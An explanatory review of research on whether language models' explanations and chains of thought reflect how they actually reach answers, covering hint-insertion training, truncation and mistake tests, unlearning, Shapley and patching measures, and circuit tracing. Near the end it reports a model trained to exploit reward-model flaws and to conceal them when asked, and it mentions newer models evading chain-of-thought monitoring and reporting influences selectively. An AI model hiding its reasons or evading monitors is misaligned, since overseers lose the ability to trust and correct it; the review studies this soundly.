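They used reinforcement learning to train two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained some versions with random words inserted into the input, and others with inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favored a wrong answer. The training data came from e-SNLI and Social IQA. The held-out tasks came from StrategyQA and ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. The table gives φ for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion.

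| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Before training, whether the models mentioned a hint was almost unrelated to whether it had changed their answer. Training raised φ, the correlation between the two, to as much as 0.664 on new questions from the tasks used in training, and to 0.691 for Qwen3-8B on held-out tasks. The other three results on held-out tasks were much lower, and neither model improved much on those tasks with random words.

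A simple rule might explain why hints gave better results than random words. The model writes its explanation after its answer, so the explanation can depend on whether the answer matches the hint. Because the hints favored wrong answers, a match usually means that the hint had an effect. A model could learn to mention the hint whenever the two match, without using any information about how it reached its answer. No such rule exists for random words. Explanations that followed the rule would still be useful to readers.

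Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. Training on hints raised Llama's score on random words from 0.048 to 0.178, but training on random words barely changed its score on hints. Training on hints did not change Qwen3-8B's score on random words. The paper's text describes the 0.178 as transfer from random words to hints, but its results table shows transfer from hints to random words.

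Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach a model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 on familiar tasks. But when this model explained its answers, it still didn't mention the influences it could now detect. The researchers conclude that supervised training taught the model to detect influences but not to disclose them. This isn't very surprising, since the training examples contained only yes-or-no replies.

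An explanation can earn the full reward just by including the word the researchers inserted, even if a reader could hardly tell that the word had changed the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question asks what he will want to do next. Llama first chose "give directions in an organized fashion", but changed its answer when the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized". After training, it explained that Remy would not worry about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion".

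The researchers also identified the influential insertions before training and didn't update the list as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from changes in the model's answers rather than better disclosure. Explanations became shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence, though the models did not start copying the question.

Siegel and colleagues warn that if developers also reward explanations that people like, a model could learn to report its influences faithfully except where people would disapprove of them. Its average score might still be high.

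### Consistent outputs and proven omissions

All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that this shows whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation describes the process inside it. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

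The objection is convincing when a model passes the test. A model may have learned from its training questions that the less flattering option is usually right when a sentence contains an adverb. If it changes its answer about Jordan for that reason, but its explanation is that secrecy suggests a hidden motive, it passes even though the explanation is false.

The objection is weaker when a model fails. The insertion was the only change to the question, and the answer changed with it, so an explanation that doesn't mention the insertion has left out a cause. Researchers can establish this without knowing anything else about how the model reached its answer. Atanasova and colleagues note that an inserted word might work indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the question. They argue that the explanation should still point to the word, which is reasonable because the model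 would have given another answer without it.

How much such an omission matters depends on what the reader will assume. Someone who asks where books can be read outside already knows that the question is about being outside, so an explanation that leaves this out doesn't mislead them. But if religion affected a loan decision and the explanation mentions only debts and income, the applicant will wrongly assume that religion played no part.

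## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it is tempting to treat the text as a record of how the model got there. The argument for this is short:

1. The model writes the reason before it gives the answer.
2. It computes the answer from the reason.
3. So the reason shows how the model reached the answer.

Even when the reason comes before the answer in the text, it is hard to show that the model computes the answer from the reason, because the model still has the question in its input and may favor an answer before it writes anything. It might favor "have fun" as soon as it reads the hamburger question, write three sentences about friendship, and then ignore them. Even if it uses those sentences, it could be relying on something other than their meaning, such as the words "a good time" or, in principle, a pattern of punctuation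 that no human reader would notice.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reason by changing the reason, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes. This tests what Cheah and colleagues call causal faithfulness, not whether the reason reports what caused the answer.

### Misleading reasons in CAGE

Rajani and colleagues ran a small test on CAGE, in which BERT reads a written reason before it answers. When they made the reasons for 50 randomly chosen questions misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the baseline of 50%. One question was what buying products can lead to if a couple is having financial issues, with the choices "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The original reason only repeated the choice "being able to use", and the researchers changed it to "buying more will alleviate stress".

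BERT evidently used the reasons, since changing them would have made no difference if it had ignored them. The paper mentions "a model trained on misleading explanations", so the researchers may have used misleading reasons in training as well as in the test. The sample is small, so the gap between 60% and 50% is only five questions.

It is also unclear how BERT used the misleading reasons. Random guessing on three-choice questions like this one would score about 33%, so a classifier could have scored 30% if the new reasons only made its answers close to random. A classifier that always chose the wrong answer a reason pointed to would have scored close to zero.

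The misleading reasons changed BERT's answers even though the researchers had made them up. A reason's effect on the answer therefore doesn't show that it describes BERT's reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran more systematic tests on a model that writes its own reasoning. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tasks.

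In one test, researchers cut the model's chain of reasoning short. They asked for an answer with no reasoning, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably made no difference. For each task, the researchers plotted how often the shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer was the same wherever they cut the chain, and a higher score means it depended more on the text.

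In another test, a separate model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The mistake therefore changed the model's answer to one that didn't follow from its reasoning.

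The table gives the scores for both tests, along with the model's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
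| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning in algebra, where the reasoning changed more than 60% of them. On the three science tasks, it changed fewer than 10%, because the model could already answer most of those questions without writing anything.

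Written reasoning can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it made the model less accurate.

### Rewording the reasoning and replacing it with dots

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether something other than the meaning of the text was helping the model. To check for information hidden in the phrasing, they had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each chain, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. The paraphrasing model didn't see the question, so it was unlikely to steer the text toward the right answer. They didn't paraphrase whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

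Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks when the reasoning was paraphrased, so a code hidden in the exact wording is unlikely to explain the gains from reasoning. But paraphrasing would not remove a hint in the meaning. For example, changing "a good time" to "an enjoyable time" still points to "have fun".

Another possibility is that the length of the text matters more than its content. A model performs some computation for every token, so a longer text allows more computation before the answer. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. This is good evidence that extra tokens alone didn't help this model. It is weaker evidence against unstated reasoning in general, because a model that has never learned to use dots might still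 do such reasoning while it writes ordinary sentences.

### Larger models and newer ones

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by checking how often the chain of thought changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, it changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also depended less on the written steps, and all models depended on them less when the problems were easier.

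The paper describes this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. A more cautious reading is that larger models can answer more questions without writing out their reasoning. The written reasoning is then unnecessary, but it could still be accurate, much as a person who knows a sum by heart can truthfully explain how to work it out. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to find out how the model reasoned.

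These results come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences per question. Reasoning models write far more, so a single damaged sentence may matter less, and the model has more chances to correct it. In 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured step-by-step probabilities in such models, which amounts to cutting the chain short. They found that the answer depended on the text in some cases and depended on it little in others.

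*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses dots for a different purpose, to test whether the answer depends on the chain at all. It considers questions with an added hint where the chain of thought failed a test for mentioning the hint. Let *ŷ* be the model's answer with its own chain, and *ŷ*′ its answer when a single "..." replaces the whole chain. The hint stays in the question both times. The score is

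F = 𝟙[*ŷ*′ ≠ *ŷ*]

and the test counts the chain as faithful if F is 1. A score of 1 does show that the chain contributed, because the hint without the chain didn't produce the same answer. So failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the chain was idle. But "faithful" is a generous label, since the chain passes without telling the reader about the hint.

### Erasing a step from the model's parameters

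Changing the text doesn't remove what the model knows. If a researcher deletes "Backpacks are used on hikes" from a chain of thought, the model can still draw on this fact, because it learned it in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase the content of a step from the model itself. Their method works as follows:

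1. The model answers a question once directly and once after a chain of thought. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the chain into sentences and treat each one as a step.
3. For one step at a time, they adjust the model's parameters to make the step's content words less probable. They change only those parts of the network that earlier research identified as a store of facts.
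4. They ask the altered model the question again, without a chain of thought, and check whether its answer has changed.

The method also measures how much each step matters. If *M* is the original model, *M*ᵢ the model after the erasure of step *i*, and *y* the original answer, the effect of the step is

*p*(*y* | *M*) − *p*(*y* | *M*ᵢ)

or the fall in the probability of the original answer. A chain as a whole counts as faithful if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer.

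Tutek and colleagues tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. For comparison, they repeated the test that adds a mistake to the text. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method changed the answer, with erasure first and the added mistake second.

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
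| Llama 3 8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Erasure changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers had kept only questions that the model answered the same way without any chain, so a test that removed the chain would have suggested that the written reasoning didn't reflect how the model reached its answers. Yet erasing the content of a step changed between 22% and 71% of the answers. Text that the model didn't need to write can therefore still match knowledge that it uses.

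Some of these changes may be side effects. To check, Tutek and colleagues asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average between 0.5% and 5% of its answers changed. The risk adds up, because a chain has about five steps and a changed answer after erasing any of them counts. If each erasure had a 2% chance of changing an answer by accident, five erasures would change it at least once in about 10% of cases. Side effects at that rate can't explain the 64% that Llama 3.2 3B reached on ARC Challenge, but they could explain a good part of the lowest figures.

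Some steps state the answer, which is another complication. Erasing the content words of "So he put the food in his backpack" makes "backpack" less probable, which may change the answer without affecting any reason for it. In an example from the paper, the step that stated the model's prediction was one of those whose erasure lowered the probability of that answer.

Tutek and colleagues also found that the more an erasure reduced the probability of a step, the more often the answer changed, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But as they acknowledge, stronger erasure also does more damage to the model as a whole. That damage could also change more answers.

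When the erasure changed a model's answer, it usually changed the written reasoning too. Where the answer had changed both with and without a chain of thought, another language model judged that the new chain supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases. In a separate study of 100 questions, people rated how well individual steps supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' measured effects, so the steps with the largest effects were often not the ones people found most convincing.

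### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer is difficult to interpret in any of these tests. Suppose a model answers the question about Jessica's visitors by writing that Annie, Melanie and Josh are coming, which makes three. A researcher changes the last part to "which makes four", and the model still answers "Three". There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model noticed the error and corrected it. In that case, it was reading its reasoning carefully.
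- The altered words were redundant. The three names were still there, and the model counted them again.
- The model had already counted the visitors when it read the passage, and it never used the written reasoning.

The researcher sees "Three" in every case, but only the last explanation means that the chain did not affect the answer. Further tests can help distinguish the explanations. If the model is allowed to continue and writes "no, that is three", it has corrected the error in writing. If removing the names as well changes the answer, the model was probably using them. If it answers "Three" without a chain, it didn't need one, though it may still have used the chain it was given.

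Erasure has the same difficulty. Tutek and colleagues list three reasons why an answer might stay the same after erasure: the erasure failed, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the chain was unfaithful. The lowest figure in their table, 22.2% for Phi-3 Mini on StrategyQA, comes from the case where erasure was weakest, reducing the probability of a step by only 18.7% on average. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower limit on how many chains are faithful, provided that the changes in the answers aren't side effects.

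If inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changes a model's answer, this shows that a false statement can influence the model, but not necessarily that the original statement did. Tutek and colleagues point out that the mistake may lead the model to follow the altered text instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

### Training a model to depend on its reasons

Developers could try to make the answer depend on the reason through training. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) first measures how much each influences the answer, using a method called causal mediation analysis. Let *x*₀ be the original question and *r*₀ its chain of thought, and let *x*₁ and *r*₁ be altered versions of each. Write *p*(*x*, *r*) for the probability that the model gives its original answer after reading *x* and *r*. In simplified form, the two effects are:

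direct effect of the question = *p*(*x*₀, *r*₀) − *p*(*x*₁, *r*₀)

indirect effect through the chain = *p*(*x*₀, *r*₀) − *p*(*x*₀, *r*₁)

Suppose a model's original answer has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.85 when only the written reasoning is altered and to 0.20 when only the question is altered. The direct effect of the question is then 0.70, and the indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.05, so this hypothetical model answers mostly from the question and hardly uses its own reasoning.

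The paper's training method, FRODO, is meant to strengthen the path through the chain. Like CAGE, it uses one component to write the reasoning and another to answer. According to Cheah and colleagues, the first component learns from pairs of chains to prefer a valid chain to a deliberately wrong or irrelevant one. The second learns from several objectives at once, including one that makes its answer depend on the chain. The paper tests FRODO on four question-answering datasets, including StrategyQA and OpenBookQA.

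If this training works, the model comes closer to computing its answer from the reason. The training could also make the model easier to mislead, because a component that follows good reasons closely may follow bad ones too. It also doesn't reward the first component for reporting why it wrote a particular chain.

Even when the answer depends completely on the written reasoning, that reasoning may leave out why the model wrote it, which is a problem for the whole argument from explain-then-answer. Suppose a model leans toward "have fun" because that option contains a verb, writes that friends have a good time together, and then chooses "have fun" entirely because of this sentence. The sentence passes every test of dependence, but it is an incomplete account of how the model reached the answer because it omits the verb's influence.

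Such omissions are a practical problem for developers who read chains of thought to supervise their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

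## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

An explanation can pass all the tests described so far and still be wrong about how the model computed its answer. Those tests change the question or the written reasoning and check the model's output, but different computations can produce the same output. For example, the two even-number programs give the same result for every number, but reading their code would show how they differ.

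Reading a neural network is much harder. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers updates each list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. Researchers who have the model's parameters can record or change these values at any point. But they can't easily say what the values mean, because the values come from training and nobody labels them.

### Whether the answer and the rationale break down together

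A modest first step is to check whether a model's answer and its rationale are connected at all. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out that a large network trained to produce both could learn each task well without sharing information between them. They tested T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E to write an answer followed by a rationale.

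In one test, researchers added random noise to the numbers representing each input word. If the answer and the rationale come from connected computations, both should fail at about the same level of noise. The researchers measured the quality of the rationales as the difference in another model's accuracy at picking the gold answer with and without them.

In the hamburger example, the model answered "have fun" up to a noise level of 15 and gave sensible reasons, such as that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20, its answer was a garbled piece of the question and its reason was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it just repeated "a indigestion". Across all of CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most sharply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20.

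This is weak evidence of a shared computation. The model writes its answer first, so a garbled answer may spoil the rationale that follows it. The two measures are also linked, because a rationale scores well only if it points to the gold answer. If noise makes the model wrongly answer "indigestion" and then explain that answer, both scores fall, regardless of how it produced the explanation.

The other test used input attribution, which scores how much each word contributes to an output. Wiegreffe and colleagues based their scores on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. For example, "friends" gets a higher attribution than "hamburger" if a tiny change to "friends" shifts the model's score for "have fun" much more than a similar change to "hamburger" does.

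They scored how much each word mattered to the answer and how much it mattered to the rationale. Then they hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by each score and retrained the model on the remaining text. Hiding the words that mattered most to the rationale lowered answer accuracy more than hiding random words did, but less than hiding the words that mattered most to the answer. Hiding the words that mattered most to the answer also lowered the quality of the rationales more than hiding random words did. The pattern held on all three datasets.

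Some overlap is expected even without a connection. Two separate networks, one that answers the hamburger question and one that explains the gold answer, would probably both need the word "friends". Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the study set loose thresholds for how similar the two outputs had to be, which may have made the tests easy to pass.

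### Comparing word contributions directly

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, scores each answer and its explanation together, rather than the model as a whole. It uses Shapley values, which were devised to divide a team's payoff fairly among its members. CC-SHAP treats the input words as the team and the probability of the output as the payoff.

Let *N* be the number of input words and val(*S*) the model's probability for its output when it sees only the words in the set *S*. The contribution of word *j* is

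φⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ [val(*S* with *j*) − val(*S*)] / *B*(*S*)

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other words, and *B*(*S*) is the number of such sets that are the same size as *S*. The formula averages how much the word adds to every possible combination of the others. (The version printed in the paper lacks the factor 1/*N*, but this makes no difference to CC-SHAP, which rescales the values.)

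Suppose only two words of the hamburger question can be hidden, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Words the model sees | Probability of "have fun" |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.30 |
| "hamburger" | 0.40 |
| "friends" | 0.70 |
| Both words | 0.90 |

Adding "friends" raises the probability by 0.40 when "hamburger" is hidden and by 0.50 when it is visible, so the contribution of "friends" is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.15 for "hamburger". The contributions add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.90. With more words, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used a random sample.

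CC-SHAP then divides each contribution by the total size of all contributions, which gives 0.75 for "friends" and 0.25 for "hamburger". It does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results. If *aⱼ* is the share of word *j* in the answer and *eⱼ* its share in the explanation, the score is

CC-SHAP = Σ *aⱼeⱼ* / (√Σ *aⱼ*² × √Σ *eⱼ*²)

which is 1 if the two sets of shares are in the same proportions, and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions. If the explanation depended on "friends" for 0.25 and on "hamburger" for 0.75, the score would be 0.60.

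The researchers tested 11 models on 100 examples from each of five tasks, which did not include CoS-E. The table gives average scores on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer. The chat versions have extra training in following instructions.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
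| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The chat versions usually did better, but even the best score was close to zero. On this measure, the words that led to the answer were nearly unrelated to the words that led to the explanation. The averaging may be part of the reason, because an explanation contains many words like "the" and "because" that depend more on grammar than on the question.

They also applied CC-SHAP to the question about where books can be read, with and without the inserted word "outside". In every model except GPT-2, the insertion changed which words contributed to the explanation but hardly changed which ones contributed to the answer. In GPT-2, neither set of contributing words changed.

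A high CC-SHAP score would not establish that an explanation matches the model's internal computation. CC-SHAP doesn't consider the explanation's meaning. "The friends made no difference" depends on the word "friends" just as much as "They did it for the friends" does, so a false denial could score as well as a true statement. Shapley values also come entirely from a model's outputs for different inputs, so the two even-number programs would get identical values. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP takes a step closer to the model's inner workings, but they class it as a measure of self-consistency, like the tests they criticize.

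### Copying internal values from one run to another

Activation patching does change what happens inside the model. It needs two versions of an input that lead to different answers. Suppose a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.90 when people eat with friends, and 0.40 when "friends" becomes "coaches". These numbers are also invented. The researcher runs the second version again, but at one layer and one token replaces the internal values with those recorded in the first run. If the probability of "have fun" rises from 0.40 to 0.75, those values carry much of the information that separates the two cases. Their effect is

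*p*(patched run) − *p*(altered run) = 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35

out of a total difference of 0.50.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, repeated this for every layer and for every token from the altered words onward, which produced a grid of effects on the answer. They made a second grid for the explanation and compared the two using the same formula as CC-SHAP. They call the result Causal Faithfulness, but "patching score" is clearer here because the score doesn't measure whether an answer depends on written reasoning.

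For CoS-E, researchers altered the words that human annotators had highlighted. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on 100 questions and also computed CC-SHAP.

| Gemma 2 model | Accuracy (%) | CC-SHAP | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 2B, chat | 58 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 9B | 58 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 9B, chat | 76 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 27B | 68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 27B, chat | 76 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

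The two measures rank the same model first but otherwise mostly disagree. The 27B chat model is second by patching score but last by CC-SHAP, and the smallest base model is last by patching score but third by CC-SHAP. Nobody knows the right ranking, so the table can't show which measure is better. The CC-SHAP scores are also far higher than those in Parcalabescu and Frank's study. On e-SNLI they range from 0.37 to 0.91, while none in the earlier study were above 0.18. The models are different, but a gap this large suggests that details of the set-up also affect the scores.

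Yeo and colleagues argue for patching because Shapley values require running the model on text with missing words, which may not have appeared in its training data. They tested both methods on ComVE, which pairs a sensible sentence with a senseless one that differs by a few words. When Gemma 2 2B chat judged the sensible sentence, Shapley values rated the differing words above the rest of the sentence in 12% of cases, while patching did so in nearly 95%. But patching measures recovery from a change to exactly those words, so it was likely to rate them highly.

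They also found that adding noise to the input, as the T5 study had done, made the model assign about the same probability to both possible answers instead of switching from one to the other. The noise had apparently stopped the model from doing the task, which is another reason not to conclude much when an answer and a rationale fail together.

The patching score is a poor guide to an explanation's content, as one CoS-E question shows. The question asks what kind of parents make the happiest child, and the gold answer is "loving couple". The 9B and 27B chat models both gave this answer and explained, in almost the same words, that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing home. One explanation scored 0.72 and the other 0.56. The 27B base model explained that birth, sex and adoption "are related to the parents, but loving couple best describes parents". This explanation scored 0.70,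 although its reason is much worse.

Leakage may raise these scores as well. When a model writes "a loving couple" in its explanation, it probably draws on the same words in the list of choices that it used to pick the answer. An explanation that only restated the answer could then produce a similar grid. Even a perfect match would show only that the same places in the network mattered for both the answer and the explanation, not what the model did with the information there or whether the explanation describes it.

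Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of the explanations on e-SNLI and ComVE, and found that models with more plausible explanations had higher patching scores. They tested only six models, and the larger and better trained ones tended to score higher on both measures. The result doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful.

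### A sum that the model explained wrongly

To compare an explanation with what a model did, researchers need to know the steps of the computation, not just where it happened. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to recover such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They trained a replacement for parts of the network, made of 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the output.

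One prompt was the sum 36 + 59. The tracing showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to reach a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the paths the researchers describe include no step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens.

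This explanation would do well on most of the earlier tests, and only evidence about the model's intermediate steps counts against it. It is a valid argument for 95 that any reader would accept. It mentions both numbers, so it would pass a test that changed one of them and checked whether the explanation changed too. An observer who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums, as long as the model added correctly.

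Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its parameters until its answers were right. The same mismatch could occur on commonsense questions, since people also explain their answers to those in standard ways.

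The researchers checked that the features affect the original model's output by changing them in that model. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

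The researchers also traced some of the model's written reasoning. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it said it had. In another problem, it had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. When the user suggested that the result was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The tracing showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5, although it wrote the steps as if it had found the cosine first. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the model's reasoning ended at the new number every time, which supports the tracing.

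### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. They chose the published cases, including the addition case, because the method worked on them. These cases show that a model can explain itself wrongly, but not how often it does.

The replacement network copies the original imperfectly, so the researchers add correction terms that they can't interpret. A step hidden in one of those terms would be missing from their account. They also group features by hand and give them short labels, which loses more detail.

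The tracing also doesn't explain why the model's attention, the part that moves information between tokens, focuses on some tokens rather than others. This gap matters more for question answering, because finding the right option in a multiple-choice question depends heavily on where attention is focused. On a question about the year World War II ended, tracing showed that the model gave the letter next to the correct year, but not how it recognized that the year was correct. Tracing might therefore explain very little about why a model picked "have fun".

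### Whether a model can observe its own processing

The model's incorrect explanation of the sum suggests that it had no access to how it computed the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models can observe their own computation at all, because the models generate explanations by the same process as any other text.

When a model writes an explanation, its layers can draw on the internal values it computed for earlier tokens, including those it used to produce the answer. The model therefore has access to some information about its earlier computation. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses this information, and the answer could differ from one kind of information to another.

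A model that accurately reports its reasons may have inferred them as an outsider would, from the question, the answer and general knowledge of how such questions are answered. A test of whether the model has access to its own computation has to rule this out, for example by comparing its reports with those of an outsider who has the same text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which cites work on self-knowledge by Binder and colleagues and by Lindsey, made this comparison using another model as the outsider. It found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but this could also come from a habit that shapes both the model's explanations and its answers.

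A stricter test changes the model's internal values but not the text, so that an outsider who sees only the text can't detect the change. Some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues come close to this. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. The researchers found features that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, and familiar names such as Michael Jordan switch them off. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model treat an unfamiliar name as familiar, or the reverse.

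So when the model says that it doesn't know, the statement depends on an internal signal and not only on the wording of the question. The signal seems crude. In one case the model credited a researcher with a paper that other people had written, apparently because recognizing the researcher's name switched off the features for being unable to answer. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model is aware of what it knows or is making a plausible guess from how familiar a name is. In either case, a signal about familiar names doesn't show the model the steps that led to an answer.

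A model can also detect what influenced its answer without disclosing it. Cheah and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to detect which inserted words had changed its answers, but it still left those words out of its explanations. Lindsey and colleagues studied a more extreme case, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was that they gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. The training also penalized the model for mentioning the flaws, and the model did not disclose them when asked.

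The tracing still found a feature for these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one case when the same messages appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Asking this model for its reasons would have revealed none of this. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes the search much easier than it would be with an ordinary model.

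### When the two accounts disagree

If a model's explanation conflicts with a tracing of its computation, either could be wrong, since the tracing may have missed a step. The two may also describe the same process at different levels of detail. "I added the numbers," for example, describes almost any method of addition. Parcalabescu and Frank note that even with a full view of a model's parameters, it would be unclear how much the computation behind an answer could differ from the computation behind its explanation before the explanation stopped being faithful.

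The next step is to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results. For 36 + 59, researchers could replace the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 2 and 3. The last digit of the sum would still be 5, but there would be no 1 to carry. If the model adds by carrying, it should answer 85, because 3 and 5 make 8. If it combines a rough estimate with a last digit, it should still answer 95. An answer of 85 would suggest that the model's explanation was right and that the tracing had missed the carry.
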